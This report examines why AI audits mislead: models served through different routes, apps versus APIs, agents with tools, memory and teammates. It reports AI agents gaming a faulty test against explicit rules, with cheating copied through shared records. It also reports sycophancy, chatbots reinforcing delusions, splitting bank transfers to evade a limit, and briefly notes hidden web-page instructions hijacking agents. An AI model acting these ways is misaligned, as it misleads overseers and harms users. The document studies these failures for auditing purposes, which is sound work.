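Watching the same endpoints over time gives better evidence of real change. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) queried 189 endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months. Using a statistical test on the probabilities behind the models' answers, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints (about 15%). Thirty-four of these suspected changes involved open-weight models. Published weights do not change by themselves, so the hosts had probably altered what they ran or how they ran it.

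The method can detect a change as small as one step of further training, and it cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. Some of the 37 changes may therefore have made no difference that a customer would notice, so the total is not a count of failed audits. The sample also left out every endpoint that does not reveal its probabilities.

*The name is not the model* reports a much narrower test from June 2026 that found a large difference in safety. The test sent the same 100 harmful requests to Google's gemini-3.1-pro-preview both directly through Google and through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. Eleven other AI models graded the responses. By their median ratings, Gemini complied harmfully with 57% of requests through OpenRouter and 12% through Google. On a cruder measure that counted only explicit acceptances, compliance through OpenRouter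 later fell from 57% to 19% within twelve days, although the model name returned with the responses still carried the same date.

The requests came with instructions to be as helpful as possible, so neither percentage describes ordinary use. The test had one author and covered one model and one router, so it can't show how common such gaps are. It does show that an auditor shouldn't assume a safety result from one route will hold on another just because the names match.

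Unlike in those two cases, the cause is known for Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model Meta released in April 2025. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two models' answers. It attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which was not the version Meta offered for download. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said the experimental model was customised for human preference and that Meta should have made this clearer. The standard version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The Decoder cautions that the differences between scores are often marginal, so the rank probably makes the gap look bigger than it was.

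Meta had some defence. As heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out, the leaderboard did not specifically forbid customised models, and Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the model's name. But a developer who downloaded Maverick because of the score of 1417 had still relied on a test of a different version.

Choosing among variants can mislead people even without customisation. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the same leaderboard in March 2025, just before the release. If 27 variants were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would tend to be about two standard errors above their true level, so publishing only that score would make the model look better than it is. It is not clear from the count alone whether Meta chose its advertised variant this way.

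Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, traces several weeks of worse answers from its Claude models to three faults in the infrastructure that served them. No special variant was involved. Starting on 5 August, the first fault sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

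The second fault occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious syntax errors into code. The third was a bug in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip. It could make the system discard the most probable next word. Engineers had unknowingly been suppressing the bug with a workaround since December 2024, and they exposed it when they removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem.

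Anthropic's evaluations missed the degradation users were reporting. The company says its tests were too noisy and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so those mistakes don't show in a final score. Privacy rules also kept engineers from looking at many of the bad conversations.

An outside auditor would have had trouble too. When the first fault affected 0.8% of requests, 100 independent test prompts would have had a 45% chance of missing it. Prompts sent in one session would have been even less informative, because a user who reached the wrong server was likely to be sent back to it. This also concentrated the harm. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. The auditor's choice of host mattered even more. On Google Cloud the same fault affected less than 0.0004% of requests, so a clean result there would have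 been accurate but would have revealed almost nothing about Anthropic's own API.

The company had a similar problem in 2026, this time in a product rather than the API. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes made in March and April. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce delays, and told users. It also shipped a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The third change was an instruction to keep answers short. Anthropic had found no harm from it in weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one test.

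At first, neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its employees' use of Claude Code reproduced the complaints. One remedy was to have more employees use the exact public build instead of the version for testing new features. Even the developer, with full access, had partly been examining a different version from the one its customers had.

### Why providers keep changing their models

A served model that never changed would be easier to audit, but customers would be stuck with its faults. DeepSeek's update of 22 September 2025 reduced two problems that users had reported, stray characters and the mixing of Chinese and English. Chauvin and colleagues list responses to new jailbreaks among the reasons for modifying a model, and few people would want a provider to leave a known weakness open to preserve an audit result. If Anthropic had frozen its servers at the worst hour of August 2025, about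 one in six Sonnet 4 requests would have continued to be misrouted.

Old versions also take up hardware that could be serving a better or cheaper model. When it launched V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek (2026) said that tests by several parties found the new model better than the older V4-Pro on performance, cost and speed. It planned to send all V4-Pro requests to the new model from 14 September, but agreed to keep serving V4-Pro after users asked it to. Those users evidently wanted the old model despite the test results, and may have built and tested their own software around its behavior.

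Providers can publish what changed in a model without freezing it, and publishing is probably much easier. Together AI already states the precision at which it serves individual models, and the host Replicate labels each deployment with a hash, a code computed from its contents. Abraham and Bucknall take this as evidence that the missing links are mostly a choice, not a technical necessity. They accept that disclosure rules would bring providers compliance costs, more exposure to audits, and some loss of flexibility.

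Pinning a snapshot also protects customers less than it seems to, because it fixes only the weights. Anthropic's 2025 faults were in the routing, server settings and compiler, so a customer who had pinned a Claude snapshot could still have received the bad answers.

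## When the model is tested but people use a product

Even if a provider serves exactly the weights an auditor tested, most people reach the model through an app. The company's software processes each message before the model receives it and each answer before the user sees it. An auditor who queries the API bypasses much of this software. Since 2025, several research teams have sent the same prompts through both the API and the app to measure the difference.

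### Between the message and the reply

Suppose one of the pharmacy's customers types "can i take 2 more" into the app. The app may change the message first. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot website that turned long pasted prompts into file attachments, so the researchers had to avoid pasting.

The app then adds hidden instructions, called a system prompt, that set the chatbot's role and limits. A plain API request has none unless the developer writes some. Wang and colleagues measured the effect of such instructions by giving Google's Gemini 3 Flash a test for sycophancy, the habit of siding with whoever is asking. Through the API, the model avoided sycophancy in 85.8% of cases. When they added an approximation of the app's system prompt and changed nothing else, the score fell by about 30 points,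 to 55.9%. The app itself scored 66.8%, so the approximation lowered the score further than the app did.

An input filter can block a message before it reaches the model. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) found that Meta AI's app blocked harmful requests this way. The model behind such a filter might readily answer those requests if it received them, but users would not see this.

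In a product, routing software chooses which model answers a message. In 2025 OpenAI announced that it might pass sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or to a model that reasons for longer. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found no indication that the API did the same. Routing can also decide which version of a product someone gets. For *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), Pu, Chang and colleagues selected ChatGPT's health mode for 50 medical questions, but it activated for only 42. The other eight were all about the health of someone other than the user.

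The app may next fetch material for the model to read, such as web pages, a drug leaflet or the customer's order history, or let it use tools. Two copies of the same model can then disagree because they read different pages. Memory similarly gives the model extra material, but about the user. If the customer mentioned kidney trouble last month, a chatbot with memory could warn against two more tablets, and one without it would have no reason to. Memory can also make answers worse. Pu and colleagues cite a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT tailored its health advice to a user's religion and failed to recommend immediate care for a blood clot in the lungs.

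After the model writes its answer, an output filter can withhold it, cut it off partway or add the number of a crisis line. How the app displays the result can also affect a measurement. Pu and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT showed a short preamble before GPT-5.4's answers and that the copy button left it out. The app's responses averaged 451 words with the preamble and 380 without it, compared with 425 through the API. A researcher who relied on the copy button would have concluded that the app's responses were shorter than the API's.

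The API also includes more than the model. Steel and colleagues observed that Google's Gemini API runs its own child-safety filter. Comparing an API with an app therefore means comparing two systems built around a model, and the API usually has fewer layers.

### Benchmark scores through the API and the app

Wang and colleagues ran probably the most carefully controlled of these comparisons. Between March and May 2026 they tested seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on nine benchmarks. Six covered general abilities such as school mathematics and common-sense reasoning, and the others covered social bias, sycophancy and expert knowledge. They asked every question five times through the API and five times through the app, always in a new conversation. A model update partway through could have looked like a difference between app and API, so they held each question until every session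 was ready and then sent all the requests within seconds.

All seven systems scored higher through the API than in the apps, by an average of 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). They were also more consistent through the API. Two runs of the same question agreed 96.9% of the time, compared with 94.8% in the apps.

The results vary a lot around the average. Of the 63 pairings of a system with a benchmark, 42 showed a statistically significant difference, and two of those, both with GPT-5.3 Instant, favoured the app. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 98.6% of a set of science exam questions correctly either way.

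The largest gap, 28.4 points, was in sycophancy. The test uses 100 pairs of posts based on a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post of each pair, the forum sided with the writer. In the other, the story is reversed so that the writer is at fault. A chatbot that takes the writer's side both times counts as sycophantic. Claude Haiku 4.5 avoided this for 72.6% of pairs through the API but only 44.2% in the app. An auditor who used only the API would have reported sycophancy in about 27% of pairs, about half the app's rate of 56%.

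A buyer choosing between systems may care more about how they rank than about their scores. Wang and colleagues compared the seven systems' rankings through the API and in the apps using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. It averaged 0.52 over the nine benchmarks. On the social bias benchmark, for example, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in the app (90.8% to 93.9%).

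Some of these changes in ranking are probably noise. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the correlation between API and product results was only 0.11, but every system scored between about 92% and 96%, so repeating the API test might also have changed the order. On the expert-knowledge benchmark, where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, the correlation was 0.96. API rankings seem fairly reliable for telling a strong system from a weak one, but unreliable for ranking systems with similar scores.

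Wang and colleagues also liken using the app to downgrading the model by a full version. GPT-5.4 Thinking lost 5.0 points on average in the app, while API scores changed by 4.5 points between GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off. The comparison is a little misleading because GPT-5.4 without reasoning scored lower than GPT-5.3 on eight of the nine benchmarks, so the 4.5 points measure the size of the change, not an improvement. The 5.0-point loss also depends heavily on one test of common-sense reasoning, where GPT-5.4 Thinking fell from 94% to 75%. Without that test, its average loss was 3.3 points.

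The gap would be only a nuisance if an auditor could reproduce the app by adjusting the API's settings. Wang and colleagues tried this, but changing how randomly the models chose words made no significant difference to accuracy on the two benchmarks they checked, and changing the amount of reasoning mattered in one case out of eight.

Adding approximate system prompts to five of the systems cut the mean absolute gap between the API and the app only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. The paper's individual results average to a smaller gap, about 3.8 points without the prompts and 4.2 with them, perhaps because the reported means were calculated over units smaller than whole benchmarks. Either way, the prompts did not close the gap. They changed behaviour, but often in the wrong direction. With them, GPT-5.3 Instant dropped from 88.3% to 63.0% on a sentence-completion test on which the app scored 91.3%.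 They did make the API about as inconsistent from run to run as the apps. The prompts came from public copies that may be incomplete or out of date, so the real ones could still be responsible for much of the gap, but an outsider can't reconstruct the app from what is public.

The biggest uncertainty is whether the API and the app were running the same model. Wang and colleagues matched them by name and documentation, but could not confirm that both used the same checkpoint, or saved set of weights. If a provider runs a smaller model in its app, some or all of the 3.4 points could come from that difference rather than from the layers around the model. This matters a great deal to anyone trying to find out what the layers do, though not to someone deciding whether to trust an API score as a guide to the app.

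The apps in this study were also simpler than the ones people use. Wang and colleagues turned off memory and personalisation. They also disabled tools, except in Gemini, which they asked not to search the web. Turning these features back on could widen the gap, or narrow it where a web search would help.

### Conversations that feed a delusion

Benchmarks made of single questions also miss problems that build up over a conversation. Kirgis and colleagues studied conversations in which a user drifts towards delusional or conspiratorial beliefs. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, using the same 14 opening messages with GPT-4o and GPT-5, through both the API and ChatGPT. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user willing to be led. For the ChatGPT conversations, research assistants copied the messages across by hand.

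Two assistants graded every reply for four harmful behaviours, such as flattery and treating a delusion as true, and four helpful ones, such as pushing back and suggesting outside help. They gave each instance one to three points depending on its strength.

| | Harmful points per reply | Helpful points per reply |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, API | 12.70 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o, ChatGPT | 7.40 | 2.39 |
| GPT-5, API | 1.95 | 5.05 |
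| GPT-5, ChatGPT | 2.26 | 3.22 |

GPT-4o looked nearly twice as bad through the API as in ChatGPT, while GPT-5 did slightly worse in ChatGPT. The GPT-5 difference of 0.31 harmful points is smaller than the standard error of either figure, so it could easily be chance. The difference in helpful points is larger, but still uncertain with so few conversations.

Because the two gaps are in opposite directions, an API test would also have exaggerated OpenAI's progress. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, harmful behaviour fell by a factor of about 6.5 in the API but only about 3.3 in the product.

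Conversation length also mattered. At first, GPT-4o reinforced delusions much more through the API than in ChatGPT, but the difference had disappeared after about 15 turns. One assistant noted that ChatGPT recommended professional help early in a conversation but began to escalate rapidly after about the seventh turn. A five-turn test would have overstated how well the product protected people who kept talking. Routing may explain some of GPT-4o's better behaviour in ChatGPT, since other models could have written some of the replies.

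Kirgis and colleagues then compared their API results from October 2025 with August results from the same endpoints, obtained by the creator of SpiralBench, the benchmark they had adapted. On the same 14 openings, GPT-5's endpoint had produced roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour in August. By October the ratio had reversed, to roughly ten to one in favour of helpful behaviour.

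GPT-4o's results stayed about the same, which suggests that GPT-5's endpoint had changed and that the reversal was not just due to different test set-ups. The endpoint, gpt-5-chat-latest, was an alias for whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT was using, so nobody should have expected it to stay fixed. Even so, a report published in August would have been badly wrong about the endpoint by October.

Each condition had only 14 conversations, and Kimi K2 may not behave like a real person in distress. The two assistants' scores also agreed only modestly, with a correlation of 0.41 across all eight behaviours, 0.52 for the harmful and helpful totals, and just 0.09 for harmful advice. GPT-5 also graded the conversations, and the main results held whichever grader the researchers used, but GPT-5 was the only grader for the comparison between August and October. The API requests went through OpenRouter,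 which may also have affected the results. The large gap for GPT-4o is much easier to trust than the score for any one behaviour.

### Whether the gap has a direction

If apps were always more cautious than APIs, an auditor could treat an API result as an upper bound on the app's risk, as testers do when they switch off a model's safeguards. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives this idea some support. The study put each of 30 suicide-related questions to five chatbots 100 times through the API and 100 times through the app, for a total of 30,000 answers. The chatbots answered directly 77.4% of the time through the API and 62.2% of the time in the apps. The figures were 80.1% and 48.4% for questions that clinicians had rated as high risk, and 24.8% and 4.6% for those rated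 as very high risk.

The pattern looks less general when the answers to the six very-high-risk questions are split by chatbot.

| Chatbot | Direct answers through the API | Direct answers in the app |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 48.2% | 0% |
| Grok | 43.0% | 2.7% |
| Llama | 16.7% | 0.2% |
| Gemini | 15.8% | 14.3% |
| ChatGPT | 0.2% | 5.8% |

Claude, Grok and Llama account for nearly all of the difference. Gemini's app was hardly more cautious than its API, and across all 30 questions the app gave direct answers slightly more often. ChatGPT's app was less cautious than the API on this group of questions, but Cantor and colleagues reached ChatGPT's model through Microsoft's Azure service, so Microsoft's default content filters may explain some of the reversal. The percentages depend mostly on three of the six questions, because the chatbots almost never answered the other three.

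A stricter app is not always safer. Direct answers to questions asking for support or advice also fell, from 91.2% through the API to 72.4% in the apps. These answers often pointed the person to a crisis line, which is clinically appropriate, so some of the apps' caution meant withholding help.

Steel and colleagues used an AI attacker to push chatbots towards harmful content over several turns. The attacks succeeded 62% of the time against ChatGPT's API and 38% against its app. But the app mostly served a smaller model than the one they tested through the API, so the app's lower rate can't be credited to its safeguards. Gemini again showed almost no gap, at 62% through the API and 67% in the app.

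In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) overstate their evidence when they conclude that web interfaces consistently moderate content more than APIs do. They sent 100 sensitive statements to ChatGPT and Gemini through both the web interface and the API, and asked several judges which answer in each pair was more restricted. With Claude Haiku as the judge, ChatGPT's web answer was more restricted for 78 statements and its API answer for five. The two human annotators, working together, counted three for the web and one for the API. For Gemini they counted six and four, a difference that could easily be chance. Agreement between the judges was poor, and when GPT-4o judged Gemini's answers on miscellaneous topics such as violence and drugs, it rated the API as more restrictive.

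The difference between a product and its API can change direction from one model to the next, even for a single developer. Pu and colleagues asked each medical question three times through ChatGPT and three times through the API. With GPT-5.3, ChatGPT's answers were easier to read than the API's, and 76% of them included a request for more details from the patient, compared with 54% of the API's. With GPT-5.4, ChatGPT's answers were harder to read, and 52% included such a request, compared with 77% of the API's. An auditor who used the GPT-5.3 differences to correct estimates for GPT-5.4 would have made them less accurate.

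The medical content differed much less. Pu and colleagues listed the conditions, tests, treatments and referrals that each answer added to what the patient had said, and measured the overlap between lists on a scale from 0 to 1. For GPT-5.3, the average overlap between an API answer and a ChatGPT answer was 0.615, only slightly less than the 0.653 between two answers obtained the same way. The levels of care mentioned in the answers, from self-care to calling an ambulance, did not differ significantly. So the API might be an adequate substitute for ChatGPT when checking which kinds of care it mentions, but a poor one when checking whether patients can understand its advice.

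ChatGPT's web interface and API can also differ in ways unrelated to strictness or safety, such as which news sources they cite. *ChatGPT as a news recommender system* (Schatto-Eckrodt et al., 2025) compared the sources cited through each. According to The Decoder, the study analysed more than 24,000 answers to news questions in German-speaking countries. Two outlets owned by Axel Springer, a publisher with a licensing agreement with OpenAI, made up about 13% of references on the web and 2% through the API. The cause is unknown, but a regulator checking through the API whether ChatGPT favours OpenAI's partners would have seen very little of this pattern.

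On average, apps seem to refuse risky requests more often than APIs do. But the exceptions are too large and too hard to predict for an auditor to assume without checking that a particular app is safer than its API.

### The case for testing through the API

Most researchers use the API because it lets them ask far more questions. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 app queries every three hours to avoid overloading the providers. At that rate, one pass through the 28,659 questions in their six general benchmarks would have taken about 24 days, so they used 858 of them. Lipphardt and colleagues could not get their automation to work on the web versions, so they entered every prompt by hand. Providers' terms of service may also restrict automated use of their apps.

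The API also gives researchers more control. They can change one setting at a time, which is how Wang and colleagues found that added instructions could change a score by 30 points, while changes in randomness had very little effect. In an app, a strange answer might come from any of the layers, and an outsider can rarely tell which one.

For many products, the API is also more relevant to test. A company that builds a talking bear on a model's API does not get the safeguards in ChatGPT's app. Cantor and colleagues give the example of a child who tells an AI-powered character in a video game about suicidal thoughts. If the game's developer has added no protection, the child gets the behaviour of the API. Testing the app would be the abstraction error in this case. In its app, Claude gave no direct answers to the most dangerous questions, but through the API it did so 48% of the time, so the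 app result would falsely reassure a developer whose game uses the API. Once the developer adds instructions and filters, however, the game is a new system, and a test of the plain API no longer fully describes it.

Auditors need evidence from an app before they can extend an API result to it, and providers could make that evidence easier to collect. Kirgis et al., Cantor et al. and Pu et al. all call for access that reproduces the consumer product closely enough to test at scale. An endpoint that uses the same model snapshot as the app, as OpenAI said gpt-5-chat-latest did, still lacks the app's filters, routing and instructions. Until such access exists, auditors making claims about an app have to send at least some prompts through it, perhaps using a small sample to correct a larger API test.

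Even testing the product may miss the experience of a regular user. Researchers comparing chatbots' answers to medical, suicide-related and other sensitive questions used fresh conversations and kept memory switched off or empty where they could. This made their comparisons cleaner but leaves open how the answers they collected compare with those from an app that can draw on months of someone's conversations.

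## When parts pass separately and fail together

Suppose an employer and a grocery delivery service compete for the only advertising slot on a web page. Two visitors, Ana and Ben, are equally qualified for the job, and the employer bids to reach each of them 80% of the time. The grocer bids on Ana 75% of the time and on Ben 25%, because Ana buys far more groceries online. Both advertisers are fair by their own measure, since each gives similar chances to people who are similar in what that advertiser cares about. But the grocer pays more whenever both bid, so a visitor sees the job ad only when the grocer stays out:

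Ana: (1 − 0.75) × 0.80 = 20%

Ben: (1 − 0.25) × 0.80 = 60%

Ben is three times as likely as Ana to hear about a job they could do equally well. An auditor who examined only the employer's bidding would correctly find no discrimination in it.

The formula comes from a proof in *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) that fair rules can combine unfairly in this way for almost any two tasks, however the page chooses between bidders. The paper also describes a repair that fails. If the grocer mostly targets new mothers, the employer may notice that too few women see the job ad and raise its bids for all women. The extra ads then go to women the grocer isn't targeting. The job ad now passes a check by gender, but new mothers still don't see it, and the employer may not be allowed to record who is a parent.

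Group averages can also diverge when decisions are combined. Suppose two colleges each admit every strong applicant, 75% of middling ones and 50% of weak ones. Group A is half strong and half weak, and everyone in group B is middling, so each college admits 75% of both groups. If everyone applies to both colleges and the decisions are independent, 87.5% of group A and 93.75% of group B get at least one offer, so applicants from group A are twice as likely to get none. Dwork and Ilvento treat this partly as a technicality, because the chances of strong, middling and weak applicants are closer together with two colleges than with one. Whether the combined result is unfair depends on which definition of fairness the audit uses.

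### Harms that need two parts

Components that are safe separately can be unsafe together because some harms require two abilities at once. Suppose one office assistant can read confidential files but cannot send anything outside the company, while another can send email but cannot open the files. Neither can leak a file alone, but they can together if the first passes text to the second. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves a general version of this. Its deliberately minimal counterexample, with only three capabilities, shows that approving every component cannot guarantee a safe assembly, but it doesn't show how often real assemblies fail.

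Security has the same problem. Hidden instructions in a web page may at worst cause a bad summary if the model can only summarise the page, but they may lead it to take harmful actions if it can also use its owner's accounts. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have described this combination, and that software engineers have long studied parts that work separately but conflict when combined. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) reports that many security benchmarks still test one boundary at a time, although real failures cross several.

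### The same model as chatbot and agent

An agent is a model that software runs in a loop, letting it call tools, see the results and decide what to do next. This software, often called a harness, gives the model opportunities it doesn't have when answering a single question.

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, gave two older open-weight models a bank's rules, which banned transfers above $1,000 and splitting a payment to get round the limit. In one example, a model without tools declined to move $2,000, but with a transfer tool it sent $1,000 twice. The study used five kinds of ordinary requests, none designed to trick the model. Llama 3.1 70B never recommended a violation in text, but with the tool it made or attempted one in 12% to 85% of runs, depending on the kind of request.

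*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on the same harmful requests, changing the setting from chatbot to agent in steps to find where refusals break down. The averages below weight the eight models equally.

| Condition | Average refusal rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 92% | 73–100% |
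| Chat, with instructions written for an agent | 94% | 81–99% |
| Tools visible, but the model is told to reply in text | 69% | 40–85% |
| Tools visible, and the model is told to act | 53% | 10–79% |

Describing the model as an agent made little difference, but showing it the tools made a large one. In the third condition, the standing instructions also told the model to call a tool, which contradicted the request for text. Without that contradiction, refusals averaged 77%. So between 40% and 60% of the total drop appeared before anyone told the model to act.

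Part of the gap may come from scoring, since another model graded the chat replies while a script checked for the harmful tool call in the other conditions. The models were also fairly small, and the researchers switched off reasoning where they could. Stronger models can show the same pattern with a smaller gap. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested harmful requests that included images and found that Claude Opus 4.6 failed to refuse 13.6% of the requests without tools and 18.1% with tools.

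Giving models tools can also reverse their ranking. In *RAIL Guard* (2026), GPT-5.3 scored better than GPT-5.2 on a test of its text (9.4% against 17.0%, where lower is better) but made unsafe tool calls more than twice as often (16.8% against 8.0%). A company that chose its agent by the text scores would have picked the model that was less safe with tools.

Long tasks give a model more chances to go wrong. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) found that GPT-4o completed unsafe tasks 5% of the time when a hostile user had one turn, and 22% over a full conversation. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate rose from 12% to 41%. Some increase is expected, because a constant 5% risk per turn compounds to about 23% over five turns. But the attacks worked considerably better when the user could adapt to the agent's last response, which isn't possible with a list of separate prompts.

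Memory adds a risk that a fresh conversation doesn't have. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, give the example of an assistant at a medical practice that stores notes about one diabetic patient and later uses them in a reply to another. To measure this risk, they filled each agent's memory with ordinary office work, stopped every 200 interactions, and asked the same 40 questions with and without the memory. They counted a violation only if the answer was unsafe with the memory but safe without it, and the unsafe content came from the memory.

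In the simulated medical and university offices, the violation rate generally rose as the memory grew. It reached 30% to 50% for designs that searched widely through old records, but often stayed at 10% to 20% for one that relied on recent records. These rates come from a fixed set of test questions, so they do not estimate how often a real office would have a leak. But they show that a test on installation day could miss a problem that develops through normal use.

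A harness doesn't always matter much. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, a preregistered study, Gringras (2026) ran 60,112 evaluations of six leading models, testing each one directly and through three harnesses. The tests covered bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and needless refusals. Two harnesses lowered the average safety score by only 0.8 points. The third lowered it by 7.3 points. It split each question among several copies of the model, and the drop was apparently in large part because the splitting removed the multiple-choice options.

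These tests graded answers and gave the models no chance to take a harmful action, so they don't contradict the tool results. The averages also hid large differences between models. With the splitting harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score on the sycophancy test fell 16.8 points, while Llama 4's rose 18.8. An auditor therefore can't apply a standard correction for running a model as an agent, and Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test.

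### Cheating that spreads through a team

Agents that work in teams also read each other's work, and this can change their behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The rules forbade tampering with the tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Breaking these rules to pass the faulty test counted as cheating, which researchers call reward hacking.

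When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents running the same model in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a file of everyone's previous submissions. The file labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Comparing 94% with 7% probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat, because the team instructions differed too. A third of the team agents cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated (44%). The teams also produced their own records, so teams with no cheats on record may have had problems on which cheating was harder. An experiment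 that planted cheats in the record gives a cleaner comparison.

| Model | Cheated with no cheat in the record | Cheated with one accepted cheat in the record |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% |

The effect is still very large, and it changes the ranking. An auditor who tested these models without showing them an example of cheating would have recommended gpt-4.1 over gpt-5.6-terra, but a team of gpt-4.1 agents would have been much more likely to copy the first cheat.

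A single-agent audit would miss this however many runs it included. The weights and the rules against cheating are the same in both settings, but a lone agent has no graded work from teammates to read. Even an auditor who suspected peer influence could underestimate it. When Vaid showed lone agents a working cheat, the number cheating rose only from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60, and crediting the cheat to an accepted teammate made no difference. In another experiment, agents copied cheats written by real agents in 48 of 84 cases but those written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84, so an imitation teammate may be a poor substitute for a real one.

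A safeguard can also pass its own test without solving the problem. Vaid added an AI reviewer that rejected 171 of 172 cheats, an excellent result if an audit tested only the reviewer. But the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it went on to cheat.

About 80% of the agents in the 17 experiments ran gpt-5.6-luna, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. In networks of 256 agents, cheating on one problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but on another problem none of 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Cheating therefore does not spread in every team, and it would be a mistake to assume from these results that it will, or to rule it out from a test of one agent.

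### Components that look worse than the system

Testing a part can also make a system look worse than it is. Suppose one recruiter shortlists 80% of qualified men and 40% of qualified women, and another does the reverse. If the company tosses a coin to decide who reads each application, qualified men and women both have a 60% chance of being shortlisted. Dwork and Ilvento show more generally that carefully combining parts that seem unfair can produce a fair system.

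Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six leading models in simulated workplaces. In some runs, they added software that blocked forbidden tool calls and removed personal details from what the tools returned. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often with the software as without it, but personal data appeared less often in all six models' replies, by 6 to 31 percentage points under ordinary instructions. An auditor who counted only attempts would have overstated how much data got out.

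The attempts still show how much depends on the protective software, since the same model could be dangerous in a product without it. Software that checks each call separately may also miss a harmful sequence of innocent-looking calls. Cartagena and Teixeira cite a study in which such sequences succeeded more than 90% of the time.

### Cost and diagnosis

A whole system with ten components that can each be on or off has 1,024 configurations, too many for an auditor to test thoroughly. Software testers often settle for covering every combination of a few components at a time. For pairs, six well-chosen configurations are enough to include every on/off combination of any two of the ten components. These six could still miss a failure that needs three components, so it makes sense to also test the configurations that people use most.

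Simulated systems can be cheap to test. Cartagena and Teixeira ran more than 17,000 interactions for about $120 in API fees. Testing a company's real system takes more resources, including staff time and safe copies of its accounts and data.

The other objection is that a failure in a whole system is hard to diagnose, and component tests do have an advantage here. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot and 3% as an agent. To find the cause, they added the agent's instructions piece by piece and measured how well the model's internal activity separated harmful requests from harmless ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.93 for the chatbot, 0.89 after they added a role description and general instructions for using tools, and 0.74 after they added descriptions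 of the individual tools.

Those descriptions were in a structured format meant for software. The score rose to 0.89 when Pan and colleagues rewrote them as plain text with the same meaning, but only to 0.78 when they kept the format and replaced the words with nonsense. The format therefore caused most of the drop in the score, which a test of the complete agent could not have shown.

Pan and colleagues used this finding to build a safeguard that judges requests using the plain-text descriptions and keeps the structured ones for running the tools. Across four models, it raised the average refusal rate for harmful requests from 24% to 71%. They had to put the safeguard into working agents and test them again to establish that improvement.

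## When the company runs systems the audit did not examine

An accurate audit of a finished product, with its tools, memory and filters in place, can still lead to a wrong conclusion about the company, because the audit covers only that product. The company probably runs others, some of which customers never see. It also stores model weights and employs the people who decide what to release.

### Riskier systems elsewhere in the company

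Portfolio blindness is the failure to look beyond a company's most visible or best-behaved system. It is an easy mistake because leading developers run many systems. Brundage and colleagues list several checkpoints of each model, research models that are never released outside the company, preview builds for partners, versions with extra training for particular customers, and weights that run in a customer's own data centre. Staff may also use internal tools with wider permissions than the public product.

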